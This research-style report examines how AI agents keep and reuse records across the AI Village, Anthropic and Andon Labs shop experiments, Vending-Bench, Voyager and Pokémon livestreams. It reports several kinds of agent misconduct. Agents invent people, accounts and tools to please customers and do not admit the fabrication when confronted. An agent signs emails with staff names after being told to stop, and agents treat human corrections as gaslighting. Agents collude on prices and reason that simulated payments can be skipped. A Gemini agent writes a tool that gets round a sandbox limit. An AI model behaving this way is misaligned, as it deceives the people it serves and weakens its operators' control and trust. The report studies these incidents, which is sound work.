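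Because there were so many cues, "invited" is the right grade for most of the week's output. But the agents' interest in the Village's past predates the February cues. Opus 4.1 wrote its retrospective four months earlier, before the museum or the retirement, and the agents chose Village history for the museum before anyone suggested it. Their interest may simply come from their prompts, which consist largely of Village chat and their own notes about the Village. That makes the Village the most readily available subject when they are free to choose.

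### The memory palace and the million notes

Opus 4.6's "memory palace" seems to have begun as an assignment, though the operators have described it as the agent's own invention. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) shows that in April 2026 the operators told each agent to build a sprawling online world where visitors could leave "a permanent mark of some sort", and to "keep adding and expanding more and more for the entire week". On the first day Opus 4.6 launched the Liminal Archive, a site of linked chambers about consciousness, which had 4,000 chambers by the fifth day.

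AI Digest's December profile of Opus 4.6 puts the Liminal Archive at 44,363 chambers. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* gave the same number of rooms for the memory palace in August, so the two are almost certainly the same project. The operators told Opus 4.6 to build a permanent, expanding world, and it chose to make that world an archive. Most of the growth came after the assigned week, when the instruction no longer applied. The profile attributes the archive to a streak of work under the heading "maximize your joy", but the April record shows the site going up under the world-building goal, so the archive can't have started with that streak. The operators also found many of the archive's memories distorted or missing, so it isn't a reliable record.

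In June 2026, a group of eleven agents had the goal "Surprise each other!" and produced many records of Village history, though the goal didn't call for any. AI Digest (2026) lists a timeline, a quiz, a bestiary of the agents, a set of time-locked messages, and a poem made entirely of lines that agents had said. Some of these served the goal, because agents who had forgotten an episode could be surprised by it. Another gallery grew to 253 pages while other agents hosted a public event in San Francisco. Its pages tracked the event as it happened, with separate pages for the doors opening and the attendee count.

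Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most. Its assigned goal from July to November 2026 was to maximise animal wellbeing, and it wrote about 122,729 web pages on the subject. In August it found that Bing had indexed about 0.14% of the site, but kept writing more pages. When the goal ended and it could choose its own project, it began "Field Notes from an Archivist Moth", which had 1,075,000 notes by 4 December. The notes became shorter and more formulaic as it wrote more of them.

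The same agent had already written 52 numbered essays in its first two days, long before anyone gave it something to maximise. The four months of maximising that came afterwards may well have strengthened the habit. Nothing suggests that the agent was saving notes for later use, and it seems to have kept going mainly because a numbered series always has a next entry.

### Failed uploads and stranded files

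Some of the February artifacts weren't where the agents thought they were. Late on 18 February, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported adding Section 46 to the handbook, but it hadn't noticed that the upload failed with a server error. In the last nine minutes of the day, five agents checked and confirmed that the section was missing. Haiku uploaded it successfully the next morning.

GitHub had also hidden the accounts of GPT-5.2 and the Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5 from anyone who wasn't logged in. Some agents could view the changes these accounts proposed, while others got an error, which led to an argument about whether one proposal existed. Other agents had to resubmit the work from their own accounts. The Village Chronicle's automatic update changed one copy of the event file while the website read another, so visitors saw old data until an agent fixed the problem.

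Haiku tried to email 34 volunteers from a park clean-up that the agents had organised, but the contact list was not in any of the agents' systems.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the finished archive of the January knowledge base on its own machine, which the other agents couldn't reach over the network. Because DeepSeek works only with text, it couldn't upload the file to Google Drive either. It finally tried to post the archive in the chat as encoded text in 12 pieces, but the first piece exceeded the length limit. When AI Digest's summary ends, the archive is still on DeepSeek's machine and several agents are waiting to decode it.

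A successful upload could spread mistakes. For weeks the agents had believed that only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, the service that publishes a repository as a website. On 19 February, Opus 4.6 came across an operator's comment explaining that whoever creates a repository can do it. Within minutes, Opus 4.6 published the handbook, which was only a day or two old. It then spent hours removing the false belief from 18 of the handbook's files, including a crisis plan for dealing with the supposed block.

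The better projects appear to have survived a move from GitHub to GitLab. Sonnet 4.6's memory file listed GitHub as suspended in December 2026, and AI Digest's project lists now point to GitLab. The list for Opus 4.6 still includes the handbook, the Chronicle and the collaboration graph.

### Records without readers

Kozobarich mainly finds that the agents keep exhaustive records and rarely go back to them. They write onboarding guides but don't point new agents to them, and they "build histories that no one reads". They also write up lessons and later learn them again. Kozobarich calls the behaviour "something like an archival panic" and compares it with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which artifacts helped later agents only if those agents used them.

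During the free-choice weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to retain a correction from the operators. In September 2025 the agents tested their own bug reports and couldn't reproduce 48% of them. In October the operators told everyone that the bugs weren't real. In December Gemini 2.5 Pro was cataloguing bugs again, and when an operator repeated the explanation, it responded as if the idea were new and wrote that this had "fundamentally re-contextualized" its situation. In 2026, according to *Saving Gemini*, the same agent wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary working through its computer.

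Opus 4.6 has a milder version of the problem. According to AI Digest's profile, the model forgets its own projects and rediscovers them later. The search tool is of limited help because an agent has to suspect that something exists before searching for it. The tool also draws its answers from the chat transcript, so it may find only a message about a document.

Records can also do harm when agents do read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses *AI Village's* best-known hallucination, the 93-person contact list of 2025, as a case study and argues that agents took the existence of a shared file as proof that the list was real. If so, the belief could spread without anyone sending a message. The paper suggests regularly checking shared facts against a source outside the system. Kozobarich describes a similar case in which the agents spent a day looking for a document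 they had hallucinated and, when humans told them it didn't exist, treated the correction as gaslighting. A history written later by the Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5 presents the episode as a formative moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over official statements, so a newcomer who relied on that history would learn the wrong lesson.

### What the agents did use again

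The clearest exception came from an assignment on 25 May 2026, when the operators gave the agents a day to improve their memories and suggested that they consider external storage. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that many settled on the same design, a short internal memory that points to a larger store of files outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed that a rule in its memory against sending duplicate messages hadn't stopped it from sending one, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 agreed and wrote a script that blocks a chat message until the agent has filled in a short check. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that the 7,500-character minimum for a memory file applies only when the scaffold prompts the agent to rewrite it.

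All of this appears in Sonnet 4.6's memory file more than six months later. The file contains an instruction to run a similar check before every chat message, the maxim that rules don't run themselves, the 7,500-character limit with the correct exception, and a description of internal memory as a "bootloader" for the files elsewhere. The file alone doesn't prove that the agent always follows it. But several agents' findings from one day in May were still in another agent's daily instructions in December, and the evidence doesn't show the same for the handbook.

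The difference probably lies in where the agents put the information, since the memory file is in every prompt and the handbook isn't.

Agents also reuse one another's work. The Chronicle and the collaboration graph both draw on the event log, and during the February week one agent published a Substack article responding to Sonnet 4.6's essays. The following week, the agents' goal was to set one another challenges. According to AI Digest's *Challenge each other*, these included an audit of events and a synthesis of essays, which appear to have used the log and the essay series. In late 2026, Opus 4.5 made a site called Quiet Words, with more than 200 short essays, each responding to another agent's work (AI Digest's profile praises its close reading). In most of these cases, the reuse produced another artifact about the Village. There is much less evidence that an old record helped an agent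 do something new outside the Village.

### What the transcripts could settle

The Village usually runs one copy of each model, so it is hard to separate a model's tendencies from one agent's history. Sonnet 4.6 arrived on the day the longest-serving agent retired, when much of the group was writing about memory and succession. It wrote 52 essays, but a second copy that arrived in a quieter week might not have. Opus 4.5 is a partial exception, because a second copy ran in a different scaffold for four months. Binksmith reports no major difference between the two, but the comparison covered competence, not how many records each kept.

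The agents also read the same chat, so when a dozen of them join an archiving sprint, it is closer to one decision that spread than to a dozen separate ones. No comparison group had a free week without the retirement announcement or the instruction to stay busy. Kozobarich calls the Village a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

Researchers could use the transcripts that AI Digest released in June 2026 to measure reuse rather than rely on impressions. The data covers about 37,000 computer sessions and includes the agent's stated goal, actions and screenshots for each. A researcher could check how often agents opened the handbook after February, whether newcomers ever did, and whether they acted on what they read. The data comes with a warning to check an agent's narration against the screenshots.

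Work on the Village has begun to appear, and AI Digest is offering grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studies of the data. In November 2026 AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* listed a hackathon, an analysis of persuasion between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a guest post on how Gemini 2.5 Pro's misalignment compounded. None of the titles is about whether agents return to their own records, so Kozobarich's finding is still based on many hours of watching.

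## Agents that run shops: Project Vend and its successors

An agent that runs a shop has a practical reason to go back to its records and check what is in stock, what each item cost and who has paid, because mistakes soon lose money. The Village's merchandise competition was brief, but Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI safety by giving agents real businesses to run, has kept shops going for months.

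### Phase one: a refrigerator and a notes tool

The best-documented of these businesses is Project Vend, which Andon Labs and Anthropic were running in Anthropic's San Francisco office by March 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge and nicknamed the agent Claudius.

In *Project Vend*, Willison reproduces part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. The operators told the model that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part doesn't tell the model to keep records, but the operators also gave it tools for keeping notes on things like balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overflowed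 the context window. These notes are task-serving, since the model can't run the shop if it loses track of the balance.

Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. When Claudius wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs staff also came to the office to restock the shop. The customers were real Anthropic employees, who talked to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius could itself change the prices in the checkout system.

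Supplier contacts from this phase are therefore not fully reliable, because Claudius's notes could list a real company that it had never messaged. Claudius was good at finding suppliers on the web, though. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

Claudius's most distinctive additions to the shop came from customers' suggestions. One employee proposed taking pre-orders for special items, and Claudius announced a service called "Custom Concierge". Another jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and so many similar orders followed that Claudius began to refer to "specialty metal items". Both additions served its task of running the shop.

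Claudius's own decisions didn't last as well. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount until one of them pointed out that they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was handing them out again within days. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the substantial challenges of this phase. The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

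### Accounts, colleagues and tools that never existed

Claudius took payments through the app Venmo, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had hallucinated. On 31 March 2025 it also hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

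The episode ended with another false record. After Claudius realised that it was April Fool's Day, its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to confused employees and then went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how the agent recovered, but the invented meeting at least gave Claudius a reason to stop claiming to be human.

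Like o3's made-up Twitter credentials in the Village, an invented payment handle can remain in the agent's notes after the session ends, with nothing to mark it as false. In a shop, a customer who has read the payment instructions on Slack can still follow them after the agent corrects its notes, and the correction doesn't return money already sent.

Other models also invented things. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users between them. In one case, GPT-5 falsely told an Andon Labs employee that it had a script that logged into the company's Amazon account with saved credentials, filled a shopping cart and stopped before the final purchase. When asked for details, it gave a name for the tool, a list of inputs and an expiry time for the checkout link. When the employee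 threatened to shut it down for lying, GPT-5 said it would stop using the workflow but did not admit that the workflow had never existed.

A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote that a four-person pricing team reviewed its prices. When someone asked for names, it wrote in its reasoning that it had none, then made up four. The same model produced a monthly safety inspection report with findings, the date of the next inspection and a link to a Google Drive file. In its reasoning, it had written that it had no such file and discussed inventing a plausible link.

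Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found followed this pattern, in which the agent makes something up to please a customer. The invented accounts and colleagues are therefore poor evidence that agents want accounts or colleagues. Agents invented most of them because a truthful answer to someone's question would have disappointed that person. Sarah is an exception, since the agent seems to have invented her unprompted.

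### Phase two: records by procedure

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The operators gave it a database for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also use a web browser, create payment links and feedback forms, and set reminders for itself. It still had no way to pay for anything, so a human had to take part in every purchase.

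Anthropic rates one procedure among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the operators' prompts made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Prices and waits increased, and both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory because they help staff avoid common mistakes. In phase one Claudius could write down a lesson and then ignore it, but now the scaffold brought up the check when it was needed, much as GPT-5.5's script did in the Village.

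Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, who served as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back through a Slack channel for the two agents. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash's management.

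A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise and did better, partly because its job didn't overlap with Claudius's. Clothius's most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, and the agent also found a way to make money on some of the tungsten cubes. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic, not the agent, chose the new sites, because employees elsewhere had felt left out.

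Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. Across all of Andon Labs' machines, however, no agent had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, despite total sales of over $14,000 and regular help from staff. When Anthropic handed Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they talked it into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

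### Notes that no sale needed

Some of the shops' records served no business purpose. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Claudius listed its achievements, including 27 notes that chronicled the "ultimate journey". Andon Labs reports another case, in which staff were slow to respond to refund requests that they had to handle by hand. The agent acting as chief executive decided that its "empire" faced a nuclear payment crisis and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks about it, including a blocked task numbered 442.

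The agents didn't need these notes to make sales, but the operators had supplied the note and task tools, and a scheduled message prompted the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions, so "invited" is the right grade. Andon Labs thinks the style came from agents escalating each other's language over time, and it saw the same tendency in models that were mostly talking to themselves. The number of notes seems to have grown as the language escalated.

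One agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Andon Labs presents this as unexpected, and it may be the closest any of the shop agents came to creating a structure unprompted. But the safety report doesn't describe how the idea arose, and it could have come from a customer. Customers constantly suggested ideas to the agents. One customer got an agent to put scores for trust and business sense in every message, and Anthropic staff persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji.

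Andon Labs also let the agents write notes that it told them were private, though staff and monitoring software read them. The notes would have been a natural place for the agents to plan for their own survival. Andon Labs found that they sought power only as far as a growing business would, by looking for new markets and more customers. None collected sensitive information about customers, refused maintenance or resisted being shut down. That counts against the idea that agents with ordinary goals already acquire resources for general use, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted of more advanced systems. The monitoring was imperfect, though, because the real-time software checked only a short stretch of messages at once.

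### A store and a café in the company's name

In 2026 Andon Labs, whose earlier agents sold goods from refrigerators, gave agents a store and a café to run. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent in each business directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, received a café. The Star's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details itself and ask for new tools when it needed them.

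Within five minutes of starting, Luna had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to get its job adverts online, according to Claw Times, a website relaying Andon Labs' post. Luna also found painters on Yelp, hired two full-time employees, and agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, opened commercial accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports two sponsorship deals, in which one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

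| | Store in San Francisco (Luna) | Café in Stockholm (Mona) |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Andon Labs' founders signed it | Andon Labs signed it |
| Permits | Andon Labs obtained them | Mona applied for food handling and outdoor seating |
| Staff | Luna recruited, Andon Labs employs | Mona recruited, Andon Labs employs |
| Accounts the agent opened | LinkedIn, Indeed, Craigslist | Commercial accounts with wholesalers |
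| Other agreements | Consignment deals with artists | Electricity, internet, two sponsorships |

The home page of Andon Market, the San Francisco store, is signed "Luna, Owner", but the legal owner is someone else. An AI agent can't be an employer or a party to a contract, so whatever Luna and Mona arrange has to belong to a company or a person. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* confirms that Andon Labs obtained the San Francisco permits and committed to $7,500 a month in rent. Andon Labs says it employs the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

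Identity checks also limited what the agents could arrange. Mona got its outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for official business. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the first application included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. The police sent the application back. Willison repeated the call for human review that had followed the Village's email to Rob Pike, and objected to wasting the time of police and suppliers who had never agreed to take part.

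When Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department, it signed with the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did so again with another employee's name. Mona may have thought the instruction applied only to the first employee, or it may have lost the instruction. Either way, the department was left with emails signed with the names of employees who hadn't written them.

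Luna faced a limit on accounts too. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, it answered sceptical comments from the discussion site Hacker News and wrote that it couldn't create accounts on such sites, even with permission. It also wrote that no human had approved that week's orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, so Luna probably acts independently mainly on small ones.

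The accounts, contracts and permits at both businesses serve the agents' task. The store's book club and Luna's line of art prints plausibly do too, since they can bring in customers. Neither agent seems to have collected accounts that its business had no use for.

The agents were worse at remembering what they had already done. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's duplicate orders on its limited context window. She explains in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" it. PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. Even if the agent forgets an order, the supplier still has it and delivers the goods. The baristas put the strangest deliveries, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf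 that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

Luna's case is different because the record still existed. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no contractual action. It looked for the policy only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and staff at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

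Neither business has made a profit. The San Francisco store had lost about $13,000 by Accounting Today's count, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found it still losing money in September. The café took in about 44,000 kronor, or $4,659, in its first two weeks, but by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

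### Whether more memory would help

Andon Labs had seen agents forget orders before it opened any shop. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each run used more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered.

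Failures showed no clear correlation with the point at which the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. This seems to conflict with Hanna Petersson's explanation of the café's duplicate orders, though the two could both be right. The benchmark result is about when whole runs collapse, and an agent can reorder napkins without collapsing. The café explanation is also an informal diagnosis of one agent. Luna's attendance policy fits the benchmark result better, since Luna didn't search the storage it had and more storage wouldn't have helped.

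The current version, Vending-Bench 2, makes the agent depend much more on its notes. A run lasts a simulated year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers and late deliveries among the additions. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary, the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, but its context window holds only 69,000 and the scaffold trims it automatically. The agent's output is therefore roughly 900 to 1,400 times what the window can hold. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, and the prompt warns it about the limit, so a well-kept notebook in this test shows competence, not a spontaneous wish to preserve anything.

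Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports findings from a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that they were competing on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents used these contacts for their task, as the agents running shops did with suppliers, but here an agent had a commercial reason to break an agreement it remembered.

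Simulated shops may also give a misleading picture of how agents treat their obligations. Slides from an Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026) show Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers are "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs suggests either making the simulation more realistic or putting the agents in the real world, where an unpaid supplier will complain.

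## Game-playing agents: skill libraries, notes and tools

In a video game, an experimenter can reset the world, delete everything the agent has stored and let it play again, which Andon Labs can't do with a café. Games are therefore a good place to test whether an agent's stored code and notes help it later.

### How Voyager stores a skill

The history of these agents starts with *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft. In this game, players gather materials in an open world and craft them into better and better tools. Voyager plays without seeing the screen, by writing short JavaScript programs that a software library called Mineflayer carries out in the game. It can improve only through what its scaffold, the software around GPT-4, stores.

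At the start of each cycle, the scaffold prompts GPT-4 with the goal "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and a list of the agent's inventory, health, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 then proposes a next task that the agent should be able to complete. Wang and colleagues call this step the automatic curriculum.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to craft a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a program and the scaffold runs it. The game returns messages that the agent needs two more sticks to make the shovel and two more planks to make sticks. The scaffold puts these messages in the next prompt, and GPT-4 rewrites the program to count the sticks and planks first and cut down more wood if there aren't enough. Programming errors go back to GPT-4 in the same way. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the error message led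 it to make a wooden axe instead.

A second instance of GPT-4 then compares the agent's state with the task and either confirms success or explains what is missing. If the agent still hasn't completed the task after four rounds, the scaffold moves on to another.

When the check succeeds, the scaffold saves the shovel program. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the program, and the scaffold converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough suggestion for how to do it. The scaffold combines the suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, embeds the result, and fetches the five programs whose descriptions match best. If the next task were to craft a stone pickaxe, the shovel program would probably be among the five. It would then be included in GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4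 could reuse its steps for getting sticks and planks.

Voyager's scaffold stores every program that passes the check, so GPT-4 doesn't decide whether to save its code. The prompt also includes the line "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." GPT-4 does pick the tasks and write the code. Voyager can therefore show how useful a library of self-written code is, but not whether an agent would start one on its own.

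### What the library added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It also reached wooden tools 15.3 times, stone tools 8.5 times and iron tools 6.4 times as fast as AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent they had adapted to Minecraft. These speed-ups are weak evidence of the library's value, because Voyager was nearly as fast without it at first. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds each version needed, with three runs per task.

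| Task | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond tool | no run succeeded | 102 (one run succeeded) |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 36 (two runs succeeded) | 19 |
| Golden sword, new world | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket, new world | 27 | 21 |
| Compass, new world | 26 | 18 |

The library made no clear difference for simple tools, but it helped with iron tools, and the only run that reached diamond tools had it. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that Voyager without a library discovered few new items in the later stages. Changing other parts of the scaffold also reduced the number of items discovered, by 93% when random tasks replaced the automatic curriculum and by 73% when the researchers removed the self-check.

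The last four rows come from a transfer test in which Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it tasks it hadn't seen before. On all four tasks, Voyager needed fewer rounds with the library than without it. The reduction ranged from 22% to 47%, though the exact percentages are unreliable because there were only three runs per task. AutoGPT couldn't do any of the tasks alone, but it completed three of them at least once with Voyager's library, so the stored programs were also useful to an agent that hadn't written them.

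### Four agents in Minecraft

By 2026 agents could build up a collection of code without a purpose-built library. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of Google's model the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster. The agents did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. Like Voyager, they played through Mineflayer, but they used a general scaffold for software work that contained no Minecraft skills.

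Google's researchers tell these agents in every environment to build reusable tools, note lessons in a memory that the team shares, and save whatever they will still need after the scaffold shortens their context. The researchers don't specify which tools to build or which lessons to note, so the agents keep records because they are told to but choose each particular tool to serve their task.

The agents kept 146 pieces of code and data available to later programs, including 42 helper functions. One helper kept a player afloat in water. Another, which more than half of all the programs refer to, stopped code left running by a program that had timed out. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, including some by each of the four agents.

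This deployment documents reuse better than most because Google's researchers kept every program and could count how often agents reused them. The agents probably used helpers more than the Village's agents read their guides because an agent could call a helper as part of its next action but would have to stop to look up a guide. Faldor and colleagues didn't run a team without the shared memory, so nobody knows how much longer such a team would have taken to beat the dragon. The session continued for about a day after the agents won, but they ran only 56 more programs.

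### Claude's knowledge base

Pokémon is harder on an agent's memory in one way, because the player spends many hours crossing a large map and has to remember which caves and buildings it has already tried. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, set up the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, followed with Gemini Plays Pokémon. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an early comparison, says that the two streams are not a rigorous benchmark. The models had different tools, and Zhang was still changing his scaffold during a run.

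According to a hobbyist's blog post, *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, Claude's scaffold included a knowledge base for it to fill in and a second instance of Claude that criticised the entries. The system prompt told Claude to rely on these records and not to trust its instincts. Hershey explained that what Claude remembered about the game from training often did more harm than good. For example, Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so it sometimes looked for a way to stay on the road and avoid the cave at Mt. Moon, though there is none. Like Voyager's library, the knowledge base was something the agent was told to keep, and Claude chose only what went into it.

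When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model was skilled at keeping "memory files" if developers gave it access to local files. Its example was a "Navigation Guide" that the model had created while playing Pokémon. Apparently nobody had asked for a guide of that name, but it counts as task-serving because it helped with the game and the developers had supplied the files. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic had praised the guide without reporting that the model had got any further in the game.

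Claude took more than a year and several new models to finish Pokémon Red, which Claude Opus 4.7 did in 2026. *on getting unstuck*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to gradual improvement rather than a single breakthrough. Claude got better at remembering, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, and the scaffold gained tools such as one for saving a screenshot to look at later. Claude had a knowledge base to write in from early on, but that was clearly not enough to finish the game. Anthropic has since showcased a run in which Claude Fable 5 played from the screen image alone, without the text about the game's state that Hershey's published starter code supplies.

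### The tools Gemini wrote for itself

Gemini finished its first game, Pokémon Blue, before it could take notes. Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes a scaffold that replaced old messages with a summary about every 100 actions. Letting Gemini write down important things was still on Zhang's list of possible improvements. Zhang had also made two specialised helpers from further instances of Gemini, one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says Zhang added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in one dungeon by itself and was making slow progress on the others.

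From the next game onward, Zhang let the model make its own helpers. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new scaffold had general tools for defining sub-agents, running code and editing a notepad. Gemini completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August and Crystal in November.

Gemini used the new tools extensively. In Crystal it solved a switch puzzle by writing a truth table in its notepad that listed what each combination of switches did. For the last battle it planned a multi-stage strategy it named "Operation Zombie Phoenix". During Yellow Legacy it kept revising its helpers until the end of the run, mostly a few for navigation and battles. The instructions for its battle strategist grew, shrank and grew again until Gemini restructured them around a master agent that hands decisions to smaller checks. Here too, the agent revised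 its earlier work because the next battle required it.

One of the tools got around a restriction. The scaffold didn't allow the long sequences of button presses that Gemini needed to rename its Pokémon. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, a second-hand summary of the Crystal run, says that Gemini used its tool for defining tools to write press_sequence, which sent the buttons in a batch. Karten and colleagues describe it as exploiting a loophole in the sandbox. The tool did no harm and served an ordinary task, but it gave the agent a lasting way around a limit its operators had set.

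Karten and colleagues call press_sequence, the truth table and the battle plan "unprompted" because nobody asked for them specifically. Under a stricter definition they are task-serving, because they helped Gemini play and the scaffold supplied the means to make them. The Pokémon runs contain no clear case of an agent keeping something that neither the game nor the scaffold called for.

The model seems to matter at least as much as the tools. In a race through Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro finished with all 16 badges in 17 days, by which time Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four.

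### When a record traps the player

In the same race, Gemini 3 Pro assumed that the left and right buttons controlled the in-game radio, when it was actually controlled with up and down. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the agent spent hours in a loop because it hadn't tested its assumption. If an agent writes down such an assumption as a fact, the loop can start again in the next session, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro's imaginary bugs in the Village.

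An accurate record can also hinder an agent. The Blue scaffold drew a map that filled in as Gemini explored, and the prompt included an instruction to explore. When the stream continued after Gemini's first win, viewers watched Gemini get lost in Mt. Moon, which it had already crossed once. They suspected that the completed map was the cause, because it had no blank areas left to guide Gemini in the right direction.

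Keeping the full history in context also caused problems. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) highlights a finding in Google's report that, once the context grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model was good at finding facts in long texts, but it still copied its own past mistakes.

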